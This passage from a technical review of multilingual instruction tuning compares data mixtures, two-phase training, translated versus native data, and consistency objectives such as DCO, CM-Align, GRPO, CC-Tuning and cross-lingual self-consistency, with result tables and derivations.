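Also, no run pairs each added instruction with an answer in the same language. Lin and colleagues argue that such a mixture is not enough, citing an earlier model, m-LLaMA, which improved on its base model only on Cross-XQuAD. But m-LLaMA started from the older LLaMA-7B and did not use Platypus, so it is a poor substitute for a controlled comparison.

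Answering in the same language as the instruction could be important for users. If the two random draws in the any-to-any variant are independent, the instruction and answer are in different languages in three-quarters of the mixed examples, and the instruction doesn't specify which language to answer in. A model could learn from this to answer a Vietnamese question in Spanish, and a multiple-choice test would not detect it. In the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, mismatched pairs did change the language of the model's reasoning. A developer using CrossIn should also check the language of free-form answers.

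### A little multilingual data goes a long way in chat

The finding that 5,000 examples are enough fits earlier research on chat models. In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) tuned Llama 2 7B on 3,200 English conversations. They then replaced 200 of these with conversations in a second language, another 200 with a third, and so on up to six languages. GPT-3.5 rated the helpfulness of the answers, and any answer in the wrong language automatically got the lowest rating.

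In most non-English languages, ratings rose sharply when a second tuning language was added and levelled off with the third, even for languages not in the tuning data. The total number of examples stayed the same, so the improvement can't come from extra data. The same happened when the team replaced English conversations with translations of them, which rules out more varied content as the cause.

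But the benefit was narrow. Scores did not consistently improve on multiple-choice commonsense questions and stayed flat on a test of logical inference. In Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which Llama 2 had barely seen in pretraining, the model now answered in the right language, but mostly with nonsense. Kew and colleagues suggest that the examples teach a simple mapping from the question's language to the answer's. The result is therefore better evidence about language adherence than about knowledge.

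In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024) asked how a developer should use a fixed amount of compute. They translated Alpaca into eight languages and randomly sampled the combined data down to the size of the English original. Models tuned on the original did reasonably well in Spanish and French, but usually very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. Models tuned on the sample took the same compute to train and did much better across these languages. In Bengali and Norwegian, which were in neither dataset, the sample worked better than the full multilingual data, possibly because longer training overfitted the model to the tuning languages.

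### Mathematics and larger models

These early studies mainly tested chat. Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, compared chat with summarisation and school mathematics. They tuned three base models: Llama 3.1 8B and two models from Cohere's multilingual Aya 23 family, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each task they started with 10,000 English examples and added up to 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They also tested Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which were not in the tuning data.

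In the 7B model, chat and summarisation stopped improving at about 400 examples per language. Non-English performance, as a share of English performance, rose by 6.8 points in chat and 8.7 in summarisation. In mathematics it rose by 22.7 points, and the model needed about 13 times as much multilingual data to reach its peak. The 35B model levelled off after 200 to 400 examples per language on every task, and it had done nearly as well with English data alone.

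The accuracies in mathematics below, calculated from the results for each language, show how much this varies between models:

| Model | Languages | English only | +100 each | +400 each | +5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 7B | Four added | 23% | 30% | 38% | 46% |
| Aya 7B | Three untrained | 20% | 28% | 29% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Four added | 14% | 41% | 42% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Three untrained | 11% | 34% | 30% | 32% |
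| Aya 35B | Four added | 61% | 64% | 65% | 57% |
| Aya 35B | Three untrained | 59% | 60% | 64% | 67% |

Llama made nearly all of its gain with the first 100 examples per language, so improving at mathematics doesn't always take thousands of examples. Those 400 examples enlarged the dataset by only 4%, so the extra volume probably doesn't explain the gain. They are also too few to teach much arithmetic. More likely, they helped Llama use skills it already had in Spanish or Chinese, much as retraining the later layers brought back French in the experiment by Rahmati and colleagues.

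Shimabucoro and colleagues report that the gap between trained and untrained languages stays about the same as the data grows, but for Aya 7B in mathematics it widened from 3 points to 17, partly because Korean accuracy dropped in the last run. Some scores are also erratic. The 35B model's fall to 57% comes mostly from Spanish, which dropped from 67% with 2,000 examples to 44% with 5,000.

Combining all three tasks in one dataset hurt the small model but not the large one. The best average accuracy in mathematics, including English, fell from 41% to 34% in the 7B model and rose from 66% to 69% in the 35B model. Training was also unstable in the small model, where Portuguese accuracy jumped from 3% to 48% between two neighbouring amounts of training data.

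The choice of training languages mattered for chat and summarisation, where languages with non-Latin scripts improved mainly when the data included Japanese and Chinese. It made little difference in mathematics, where the best non-English average was 37.4% after adding only Spanish and French and 36.6% after adding Japanese and Chinese. The best mixture for mathematics may therefore not produce good summaries in Korean.

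### Mixing reasoning with ordinary instructions

Data for reasoning models is more expensive, because each example contains a long worked solution. In September 2026, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Multilingual Bridges*, tested whether ordinary instruction data could replace some of it. They tuned Tiny Aya, a base model with 3.35 billion parameters that supports about 70 languages, on a mixture of three kinds of data:

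- **English reasoning:** about two million worked solutions in mathematics, science and general subjects.
- **Translated reasoning:** a selection of such solutions in 44 other languages, with fewer than 5,000 in most of them.
- **Ordinary instructions:** about 4.9 million examples in 67 languages, with answers but no reasoning.

Every training batch contained all three kinds. For comparison, the team trained a second model on the same data but with all the reasoning in English. Averaged over non-English languages, the results were:

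| Test | Accuracy, English-reasoning model | Accuracy, mixed model | In user's language, English-reasoning model | In user's language, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 18.6 | 11.1 | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Open-ended writing | 85.3 | 85.8 | 10.5% | 95.2% |
| Following precise instructions | 52.8 | 50.7 | 7.9% | 96.8% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 72.3 | 70.7 | 28.4% | 98.3% |
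| Questions about local culture | 42.6 | 39.8 | 15.2% | 93.8% |

On a sixth test, school mathematics, the share of reasoning in the user's language rose from 0.8% to 96.5%, and accuracy fell by no more than 3 points. The team describes the overall loss of accuracy as minimal. That is fair for most of the tests, but in advanced mathematics the mixed model scored two-fifths lower than the other model.

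Ordinary instructions improved both accuracy and consistency. In a smaller experiment, Mofakhami and colleagues kept translated reasoning, in ten languages, at 10% of each batch and replaced some of the English reasoning with ordinary instructions. They compared the models after the same number of training steps, so the differences can't be due to the amount of training. On school mathematics in languages without translated reasoning, raising the share of ordinary instructions from zero to 10% increased use of the question's language from 46% to 89% and accuracy from 49% to 67%. The best share was about 20% to 30%. At 40%, the model began to skip reasoning altogether.

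This suggests that a model can learn which language to use from examples that are easy to collect, and apply it to reasoning. It doesn't show that the model can do so in a language missing from its instruction data, because the ordinary instructions covered these languages too.

Training on translated reasoning in more languages also made models more likely to use the language of the question, even when the training data had no translated reasoning in that language. On school mathematics problems, they did so 14% of the time after training on one other language, 35% after two and 60% after ten. On a test of precise instructions, the rate rose only from 10% to 16%. Accuracy stayed roughly the same, so the additional languages did not seem to compete with one another. The ten-language model probably also saw more translated reasoning in total, which may account for some of the increase.

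English reasoning was still necessary for mathematics. As the team added English solutions to the multilingual data, accuracy in mathematics kept rising, but open-ended writing hardly improved after the first 10% of the English data.

The team measured the high language rates with the instruction "Think in the same language as the prompt" placed before each question. Without it, the model may go back to English. The study also didn't measure whether the model gives the same answer in different languages. Reasoning separately in each language could make the answers less consistent, since the model could make different mistakes in each.

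### All languages together, or English first?

Many developers already have a model tuned on English and would rather extend it than start again. Mofakhami and colleagues compared their mixture with two ways of extending such a model, using ten languages besides English. The first was sequential training, on English reasoning and then on the other languages. The second was to train separate models for five regions and average their weights.

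The averaged model was the most accurate, but it often reverted to English. In the ten training languages, it answered in the language of the question 59% of the time on school mathematics, 17% on precise instructions and 49% on everyday reasoning, compared with 99%, 95% and 100% for the mixed model. Sequential training kept the model in the user's language more reliably, even in languages it had not trained on, but lowered accuracy. When the sequentially trained model used the wrong language, it could switch to any of several, whereas the mixed model nearly always switched to English, which is easier for a developer to detect and correct because it is predictable.

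The experiments compare the paper's data mixture only with sequential training and averaging, although the paper presents them as a direct test against earlier ways of preventing forgetting, such as updating only some layers or changing the training objective. The results therefore don't show that a better data mixture makes it unnecessary to limit weight changes or use a different objective.

Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about sequential training. They tuned two base models on Alpaca in English, then on MultiAlpaca, a similar dataset in 11 other languages, and compared the results with training on both at once:

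| Base model | Training | English average | Multilingual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | English first | 37.1 | 33.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Both together | 37.1 | 27.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | English first | 26.5 | 42.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Both together | 33.5 | 28.9 |

The team says that training in two phases is better overall, including in English. But in its own table, Mistral's English score was the same either way, and LLaMA-3's was higher with the mixture.

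The multilingual advantage of two-phase training comes entirely from XQuAD, one of four tests. LLaMA-3 scored 73.7 on XQuAD after training in two phases and only 13.9 after training on the mixture. On MLQA, another question-answering test, the gap was far smaller (59.7 against 48.0). This suggests the form of the answers affected the XQuAD scores. Without XQuAD, the mixture leads by 29.8 to 24.9 for Mistral and by 34.0 to 32.4 for LLaMA-3. Two-phase training had a larger lead with a second pair of datasets, 37.2 to 18.6 for Mistral and 36.6 to 21.7 for LLaMA-3. The order of training may therefore matter less than the datasets and tests, and these results are not a strong reason to prefer two phases.

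### What happens to English in the second phase

English performance can also drop when the second phase leaves English out. Aggarwal and colleagues also took the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral and LLaMA-3 released by their developers and tuned them on MultiAlpaca. The English average fell from 44.9 to 33.2 for Mistral and from 37.2 to 17.8 for LLaMA-3. LLaMA-3 also fell in other languages, from 40.5 to 30.1. By contrast, the models that the team had first tuned on Alpaca improved in both English and the other languages.

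The team proposes that forgetting depends on how similar the instructions in the two phases are. To measure similarity, they used a language-independent model to turn each example into a list of numbers, averaged these over each dataset, and compared the averages. Alpaca and MultiAlpaca had a similarity of 0.92. The released Mistral model's training data is not public, so the team used the model's own answers instead and got 0.75.

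Similarity may well matter, but the released models also started with much higher English scores, which left more room for a drop. Their earlier training was longer and better than a single round on Alpaca. Post-trained models were also the ones that got worse in the studies of English-only training. A fairer test would start from equally capable models and vary only the second dataset.

One remedy is replay, which mixes some English data back into the second phase. Adding an English version of the multilingual data, equal to 10% of its size, raised the English average after the second phase from 33.2 to 40.4 for Mistral and from 17.8 to 34.5 for LLaMA-3. Multilingual scores rose from 30.2 to 35.9 for LLaMA-3 but fell from 30.2 to 27.6 for Mistral.

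Developers without suitable English answers can have the first-phase model write them. With 5% of this model-written data, English scores were 39.4 for Mistral and 23.6 for LLaMA-3. Raising the share to 10% made no difference for Mistral but removed the benefit for LLaMA-3. The right amount is hard to predict, so a developer would need to test several.

### Is translated data good enough?

Most of these mixtures rely on translated examples, which can contain unnatural wording and mistakes. The examples also reflect what English speakers tend to ask about, which may be a bigger problem.

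Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, compared translated examples with ones that volunteers had written in Spanish, Russian or Chinese. They tuned eight base models, each in one language at a time. The translated sets were the same size as the native ones and came from English examples in the same collection, translated by Google Translate or by Cohere's Command R. These are the average scores over the eight models, calculated from the published results:

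| Test | Source of test | Native data | Command R translation | Google translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, Chinese exams | Chinese | 53.6 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| C-Eval, Chinese exams | Chinese | 52.7 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| TyDi QA, Russian questions | Russian | 28.3 | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| XQuAD, finding answers in a text | English | 25.1 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | English | 23.1 | 22.0 | 23.4 |
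| M-MMLU, exam questions | English | 42.2 | 41.5 | 41.6 |

Native data was better than translated data on the tests written in Chinese or Russian and on XQuAD, where the model has to write out its answer. On translated mathematics and multiple-choice questions, the source of the data made almost no difference. A developer who trained on translations and tested only on translated exams could wrongly conclude that native data has no advantage.

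To test whether translation errors were to blame, the team translated the native examples into English and back, which kept the native content but added the errors of two translations. On CMMLU, five models trained on these examples did better than models trained on translations from English in all ten comparisons. For instance, Qwen1.5-4B scored 63.7% with native examples that Command R had translated twice, and 59.3% with English examples that Command R had translated once. So for Chinese, the content of the examples seems to matter more than translation errors. The Russian results were less clear, because the twice-translated data did better in only six of ten comparisons.

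This seems to conflict with Kew and colleagues, who found no significant difference between native and translated conversations. But their mixtures had only 200 examples for each added language, and the main effect was that the model answered in the right language. A model can learn that just as well from translated examples as from native ones. Native data is more likely to help when the model has to answer questions about local subjects.

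Translated data may be better than native data for consistency, because it gives every language the same questions and answers. Native data could make a model more accurate on Chinese exams or Russian history without making its answers agree across languages. Neither study measured this.

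## Can a different training objective or smaller weight changes preserve other languages?

Besides adding examples in other languages, developers can try to protect those languages during instruction tuning by changing the objective, for instance by penalising large weight changes or rewarding the model for giving the same answer in different languages. Several such methods improve accuracy or consistency in other languages. But the experiments started from base models or finished chat models, and none tested a method on a model that had just been tuned on English alone. The results are therefore better evidence that a new objective can strengthen weak languages than that it can stop English tuning from harming them.

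### Holding the weights near their starting values

The most direct way to limit forgetting is to limit how far the weights move. LoRA and model merging both keep part of the original model, with mixed results. In their artificial grammar experiments, Luo and colleagues tried a penalty on movement itself. After each ordinary update, they moved every weight slightly back toward its pretrained value θ₀:

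θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. On its own, the penalty would undo most of a weight change in about 1/(ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, for example, that is 100,000 steps, so a penalty this weak would hardly affect an instruction-tuning run of a few thousand steps.

A strong enough penalty preserved the model's internal representation of the unused grammar rules for the whole run, while a weaker one only delayed the loss. But at every penalty strength, the model quickly stopped using those rules in its output. Suppressing them takes only a small change to the weights, which the training gradient maintains despite the penalty. If languages behave the same way, the penalty could preserve a model's French while the model kept replying in English. The French would be easier to restore later, but a French speaker would notice no benefit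 until then.

Ordinary weight decay, a common setting in training, uses the same formula with zero in place of θ₀. It pulls the weights away from their pretrained values, and in the experiments strong decay made the representations disappear sooner. (With LoRA, decay should have the opposite effect, because shrinking the added matrices brings the model back toward the original.)

The experiments can't show how much the penalty would slow down learning, because the fine-tuning data left out some of the old rules and contained no new ones. Instruction tuning, however, has to teach the model something new. The team did not try the penalty on its English-French model, which would have been a more realistic test.

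### Making two languages agree

Direct consistency optimization (DCO) restricts the model's answers instead of its weights. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) bases DCO on a definition of consistency that uses translation. A model can answer a Swahili question directly, or it can answer an English translation of the question and have its answer translated back into Swahili. The model is consistent if both routes give similar probabilities to each possible answer.

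The definition allows the answer's probability to differ between the two routes, since this may happen even when a model knows the answer. For example, Google's Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is", but only 0.13 after the German translation of that phrase.

The objective for Swahili questions has two parts. One rewards the model for agreeing with the translated English answers, and the other penalises it for moving away from its original Swahili answers. Let π be the probabilities of the model in training, p_sw the original model's probabilities in Swahili, and p_en its probabilities in English after translation. The loss is:

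L = KL(π ‖ p_sw) − β_sw Σ π(y) log p_en(y)

The KL divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/p_sw(y)), measures how far the model has moved from the original. The strength β_sw sets how much the English answers count. Combining the two sums gives:

L = Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log(p_sw(y) × p_en(y)^β_sw)]

Apart from a constant, this is the KL divergence between π and the product in the inner brackets, once that product has been rescaled to add up to 1. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical, so the best solution is:

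π(y) ∝ p_sw(y) × p_en(y)^β_sw

The formula for English questions swaps the roles of the two languages and has its own strength, β_en. Liu and colleagues call the solution a weighted geometric mean, but its powers add up to more than 1, so it gives the most likely answer a higher probability than an ordinary weighted geometric mean would. If both languages give an answer a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative 0.2, the solution gives the first answer 0.94.

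Now suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in English, but 0.3 and 0.7 in Swahili. With both strengths at 1, the products are 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.63 and 0.37 in both languages. The first answer is now the more likely one in Swahili, and its probability in English has fallen from 0.8 to 0.63.

A developer who trusts the English answers more can set the strength to 2 for Swahili and 1/2 for English:

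| | Product for answer 1 | Product for answer 2 | Probability of answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 0.3 × 0.8² = 0.192 | 0.7 × 0.2² = 0.028 | 0.87 |
| English | 0.8 × √0.3 ≈ 0.438 | 0.2 × √0.7 ≈ 0.167 | 0.72 |

Swahili moves a long way and English only a little. The probabilities now differ, but only in confidence, which the definition allows. The team proves that this holds whenever the two strengths multiply to 1 and translation is perfectly reversible.

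The formula doesn't take into account which answer is right. If the second answer was correct, the training has replaced a correct Swahili answer with a wrong one. We can still expect better accuracy because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, and a language in which the model spreads its probability evenly has little influence on the product. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average entropy (a measure of uncertainty) was 0.98 on questions it got wrong and 0.41 on those it got right. Applying the formula exactly would give this model an accuracy of 77.0% on a multilingual exam, compared with 72.5% for the original model in English.

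DCO trains the model's score for each candidate answer toward the loss's known solution, log p_sw(y) + β_sw log p_en(y), because minimising the loss directly would require sampling new answers at every step. It needs the same questions and candidate answers in both languages, but nobody has to mark the correct answers.

### What DCO improves, and when English pays for it

Liu and colleagues compared DCO with three other methods on MMMLU, a human-translated version of the MMLU exam questions, in 12 languages. SFT trained on the correct answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) used pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer and made the model favour the correct one more than it originally did. CALM also used preference pairs, but took the majority answer across languages as the preferred one, so like DCO it needed no correct answers. These are the average changes over five models with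 8 to 14 billion parameters, calculated from the published results:

| Method | Needs correct answers | Consistency (RankC) | English accuracy | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Yes | +1.8 | +1.9 | +3.0 |
| DPO | Yes | +6.6 | +4.6 | +6.6 |
| DPO, then DCO | Yes | +8.9 | +4.3 | +6.4 |
| CALM | No | +2.4 | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| DCO | No | +6.9 | +2.7 | +4.3 |

DCO used no correct answers in training but increased consistency about as much as DPO, though DPO improved accuracy more. Using DCO after DPO gave the highest consistency in four of the five models. In the fifth, Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, DCO worked better alone.

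Higher accuracy can't explain all of DCO's effect on consistency, since Aya Expanse gained 5.3 points of consistency but only 0.5 points of accuracy. A shared preference for certain answer letters is also an unlikely explanation, because the largest gains came on BMLAMA, where the answers are words. Aligning English with one other language at a time raised RankC on that test by 12 to 17 points in the largest models of each family. The effect also spread to new subjects. After DCO on just 390 microeconomics questions, Qwen2.5-14B became 10 to 11 points more consistent on questions about anatomy, genetics and mathematics.

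English can lose a lot when the other language is weak. The team aligned English with Swahili and with Yoruba, using different strengths:

| Pair | Strength for English, other language | English accuracy | Other language's accuracy | RankC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Swahili | 1, 1 | −4.8 | +2.3 | +9.8 |
| English–Swahili | 10, 0.1 | −11.7 | +0.2 | +10.1 |
| English–Swahili | 0.1, 10 | Slightly up | +4.2 | +7.2 |
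| English–Yoruba | 1, 1 | −15.9 | −1.2 | +11.5 |
| English–Yoruba | 10, 0.1 | −20.0 | −1.2 | +9.7 |
| English–Yoruba | 0.1, 10 | +3.0 | +1.4 | +6.0 |

With equal strengths, the model became much more consistent in English and Yoruba but less accurate in both. A developer who looked only at consistency would have preferred that version to the last one, which was better in both languages. Accuracy on a small validation set is a safer guide for choosing the strengths.

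DCO is designed for questions with a fixed list of candidate answers. For questions without one, the team tried reinforcement learning on the same objective in English and Chinese. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 89.2% to 90.0% in English and from 83.6% to 86.8% in Chinese. The overlap between the problems it solved in the two languages rose from 84.7% to 86.9%. If errors in the two languages were independent, the higher accuracy alone would have raised the overlap by about 3 points, so this small experiment does not show a gain in consistency beyond what higher accuracy would produce.

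### English answers as the standard

CM-Align also uses a model's English to improve its other languages, but it works with complete written answers. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CM-Align*, built the training data in three steps:

1. The model writes 30 answers to each question in English. The one most similar to the rest becomes the reference. In mathematics, this means an answer with the most common final number.
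2. The model writes 30 answers to the same question in each other language. The closest to the English reference becomes the preferred answer, and the furthest from it the rejected one.
3. DPO trains the model on these pairs, together with some ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers.

Choosing the most typical English answer filters out occasional mistakes. But if the model usually gets a question wrong in English, the method trains it to make the same mistake in every language. The method also takes a fair amount of compute, since a question in five languages requires 150 sampled answers.

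The team trained a version that also used the correct answers and tested it on school mathematics in ten languages. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average accuracy rose from 58.8% to 65.8%, compared with 62.6% after SFT on translated solutions. In the five languages that were not in the training data, it rose from 53.3% to 59.4%. The model improved in every language, but English gained the most, at 10 points, so the other languages fell slightly further behind it.

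### Four methods on the same facts

von Rad and colleagues compared DCO and CM-Align with SFT and with their own form of GRPO. They started from the base models OLMo-2, which learned mostly from English text, and the more multilingual Qwen-2.5. The training data was PolyFact's training set, which covers 56,324 facts from the public database Wikidata in 12 languages. All four methods used LoRA.

In an early version of the dataset, some names were correct answers far more often than others, and a program that always picked the most common name got 70% of the questions right without reading them. A model could have learned this shortcut and applied it in every language, which would have made it look more consistent than it was. Drawing the wrong options from the same pool of frequent answers reduced the program's score to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

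In the team's version of GRPO, the model makes eight attempts at each fact, and each attempt consists of separate answers in all 12 languages. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong option earns 0, and a reply that matches none of the options loses half a point. An attempt that is right in all 12 languages earns an extra point:

R = Σ r_language + bonus

Twelve correct answers therefore earn 13 points, while 11 correct answers and one wrong option earn 11, so getting the last language right adds two points instead of one.

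Standard GRPO would compare answers only within one language. Here, all eight multilingual attempts form a single group, which the team says concentrates training on facts that the model answers inconsistently across languages. That may not be quite right. If the algorithm compares the eight totals, the model learns from a fact only when the totals differ between attempts. If it always gets a fact right in English and wrong in Swahili, its answers are inconsistent across languages, but every attempt gets the same total, so it learns nothing from that fact.

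The results are changes in percentage points from the base model. Free recall means writing the answer without seeing any options, and Global-MMLU is a harder exam-style test:

| Model and method | PolyFact accuracy, high- / low-resource languages | PolyFact RankC | Right in all 12 languages | Free recall, trained / new languages | Global-MMLU, high- / low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
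| OLMo-2, SFT | +4.1 / +3.7 | −0.6 | +0.1 | +1.3 / −0.3 | +0.1 / −1.1 |
| OLMo-2, DCO | +0.9 / +2.0 | +5.9 | +4.7 | +6.3 / +4.0 | +0.7 / −0.6 |
| OLMo-2, CM-Align | +3.1 / +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.6 | +11.8 / +8.9 | −0.4 / −1.5 |
| OLMo-2, GRPO | +2.7 / +1.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +8.4 / +5.9 | +0.6 / −0.1 |
| Qwen-2.5, SFT | +6.9 / +5.8 | +3.3 | +3.4 | +2.8 / +4.1 | −1.3 / −2.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, DCO | +5.2 / +5.8 | +5.9 | +6.5 | −0.6 / +0.1 | −0.4 / −0.5 |
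| Qwen-2.5, CM-Align | +2.9 / +1.8 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +5.6 / +3.2 | −2.0 / −3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5, GRPO | +5.2 / +3.4 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +9.4 / +8.2 | −0.6 / −2.1 |

No method was best on every measure. SFT raised accuracy on PolyFact itself the most for both models. DCO was clearly best for consistency, but with Qwen-2.5 that didn't improve recall of facts without answer options. This may be because DCO mainly shifts probability among the model's existing candidate answers, which helps little when the model has to produce the answer itself.

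For free recall, the best method depended on the model. CM-Align, which treats English answers as the standard, came first with OLMo-2, whose English is far better than its other languages. OLMo-2 answered 62.9% of the questions correctly in English but only 7.9% in Arabic, so its English answers could do a lot to improve its other languages. GRPO, which doesn't treat any language as the standard, was best with Qwen-2.5. The team concludes that a developer should choose the method according to how English-centric the base model is. This makes sense, but it rests on two models that differ in many other ways, and small differences between methods could be due to chance.

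Better access to knowledge also explains only part of the gains in free recall. Before training, OLMo-2 often gave incoherent answers, such as random numbers or the word "what", and most of GRPO's improvement came from reducing such answers. Some came from answering in the right language. For example, the original model retrieved "London" for a Spanish question but failed to write "Londres", which it could do after GRPO.

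The losses in other abilities were mostly small. Every method lowered Qwen-2.5's scores on Global-MMLU. The largest drop was 3.2 points, in low-resource languages after CM-Align, and the smallest was about half a point, after DCO. DCO's objective includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, which the GRPO runs lacked. That may have helped, but the methods differ in too many ways to be sure. DCO applies the penalty to questions in every language it trains on. A penalty calculated only on English questions would not directly prevent changes to the model's answers in other languages, such as Swahili.

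GRPO also changed which languages individual neurons responded to. In OLMo-2, the number of neurons that responded mainly to English rose by 38%, while the numbers for Bengali and Swahili fell by about a third. Accuracy on the low-resource languages as a group still went up, so this shift doesn't prove any harm. It suggests that a model can improve in other languages while relying more on English internally.

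More training on parallel text was a poor substitute for these methods. After both models were further pretrained on 235.5 million tokens, mainly from translated TED talks, free recall in the trained languages fell by 7.5 points in OLMo-2 and 8.8 in Qwen-2.5. OLMo-2's scores on the PolyFact questions barely changed, so it had probably lost few facts but become worse at producing answers.

### Adding English activations to other languages

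CC-Tuning changes how information flows through the model and leaves the loss as it is. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CC-Tuning*, pass each non-English training question through the model together with its English translation. A small added component picks the most useful layer of the English pass. The method then adds that layer's feed-forward activation, f_en, to the first layer's activation in the non-English pass, f₁, just before the answer starts:

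f₁′ = f₁ + f_en

Users don't supply English translations of their questions, so the finished model has to estimate the English activations from the non-English ones. It does this with a matrix fitted to activations from 1,000 pairs of translated questions. Average scores with this matrix were within 0.6 points of those with real translations.

They tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 20,236 instructions in more than 60 languages. CC-Tuning did better than ordinary SFT on the same data on all six tests with Llama and on five with Qwen, but many of the gains were small:

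| Test | Llama, SFT | Llama, CC-Tuning | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, CC-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 31.9 | 38.4 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Choosing a story ending | 65.2 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 71.4 |
| Exam questions | 40.2 | 40.7 | 50.1 | 49.7 |
| Open questions | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| Finding answers in a text | 60.4 | 61.9 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| Summaries (word overlap) | 12.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 12.5 |

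The largest gain, on the first test, is hard to interpret because part of it may come from Llama giving valid answers more often. After ordinary SFT, Llama scored below the roughly 33% expected from guessing among the test's three options.

The added computing time is modest, with training taking 12% to 16% longer and answering about 10% longer. The developer also has to translate every training question into English and run a modified model.

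CC-Tuning seems poorly suited to English-centric data. When the team added an English copy of every training example, so that more than half of the data was in English, CC-Tuning did worse than ordinary SFT on all three multiple-choice tests with both models. On story endings, Qwen scored 64.7% with CC-Tuning and 71.6% without it. The team attributes this to pairing English questions with their own English versions, which gives the model nothing to transfer. If so, the method would help even less when all the data is in English. The study didn't measure whether the tuned models had forgotten anything.

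### Rewarding agreement without correct answers

A developer who has only English questions can still train a model in other languages. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, took 1,000 English school mathematics problems, without their answers, and had the model translate them itself. The model then wrote 32 solutions to each problem in each of ten languages. The reward for a solution depends on how common its final answer is among all the solutions in all the languages:

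reward = log(share of solutions with that answer)

Suppose 60% of the solutions to a problem give the answer 12, 30% give 14 and 10% give 15. The rewards for these answers are ln 0.6 ≈ −0.51, ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30. With these rewards, GRPO makes the answer 12 more likely in every language, whether or not it is correct. The method works if the most common answer is usually the right one.

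On a test in 11 languages, average accuracy rose in all three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The comparison is with SFT on English reasoning, starting from the same models:

| Model | Before | After English SFT | After agreement training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 33.1 | 37.6 | 40.9 |
| 7B | 44.2 | 55.9 | 59.3 |
| 14B | 55.2 | 75.6 | 76.9 |

Including other languages in the reward helped the 7B model much more than the smallest model, which has 1.5B parameters. The 7B model gained about 15 points when the reward used all languages, but only 4.6 when it depended only on agreement within each language. The 1.5B model gained 7.8 and 5.6 points, respectively. After training on only Bengali and French, the 7B model also gained an average of 18.2 points in the languages it had not trained on.

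Some of the improvement may come from presenting answers better. The 7B model started at 49.2% in Chinese, but Liu and colleagues measured 83.6% for the same model on Chinese versions of problems from the same collection. This gap suggests that the original model could often solve these problems but didn't give its answers in a form the scoring program recognised. Training on agreement would tend to correct this, because an unreadable answer can't match the others.

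English accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in the two larger models and fell from 52.4% to 50.3% in the smallest, which is within the noise on 250 problems. In the 7B model, SFT on English reasoning lowered Swahili accuracy from 19.8% to 8.8%, although the average over all languages rose by almost 12 points. Agreement training left Swahili at 17.6%, a drop small enough to be chance. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a different objective avoids a loss caused by English-only tuning. However, the two methods also used different data, and in the 14B model Swahili accuracy rose from 40.4% to 54.0% after English SFT.

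The models tuned on English typically reasoned in English before replying in the user's language, while those trained for agreement reasoned in the language of the question and used about a third as many tokens. The main drawback of agreement training is the computation it takes, about 1.6 million sampled solutions in total. It also works only where a program can tell whether two answers match, as with numbers, so it can't yet replace instruction data for conversation or writing.
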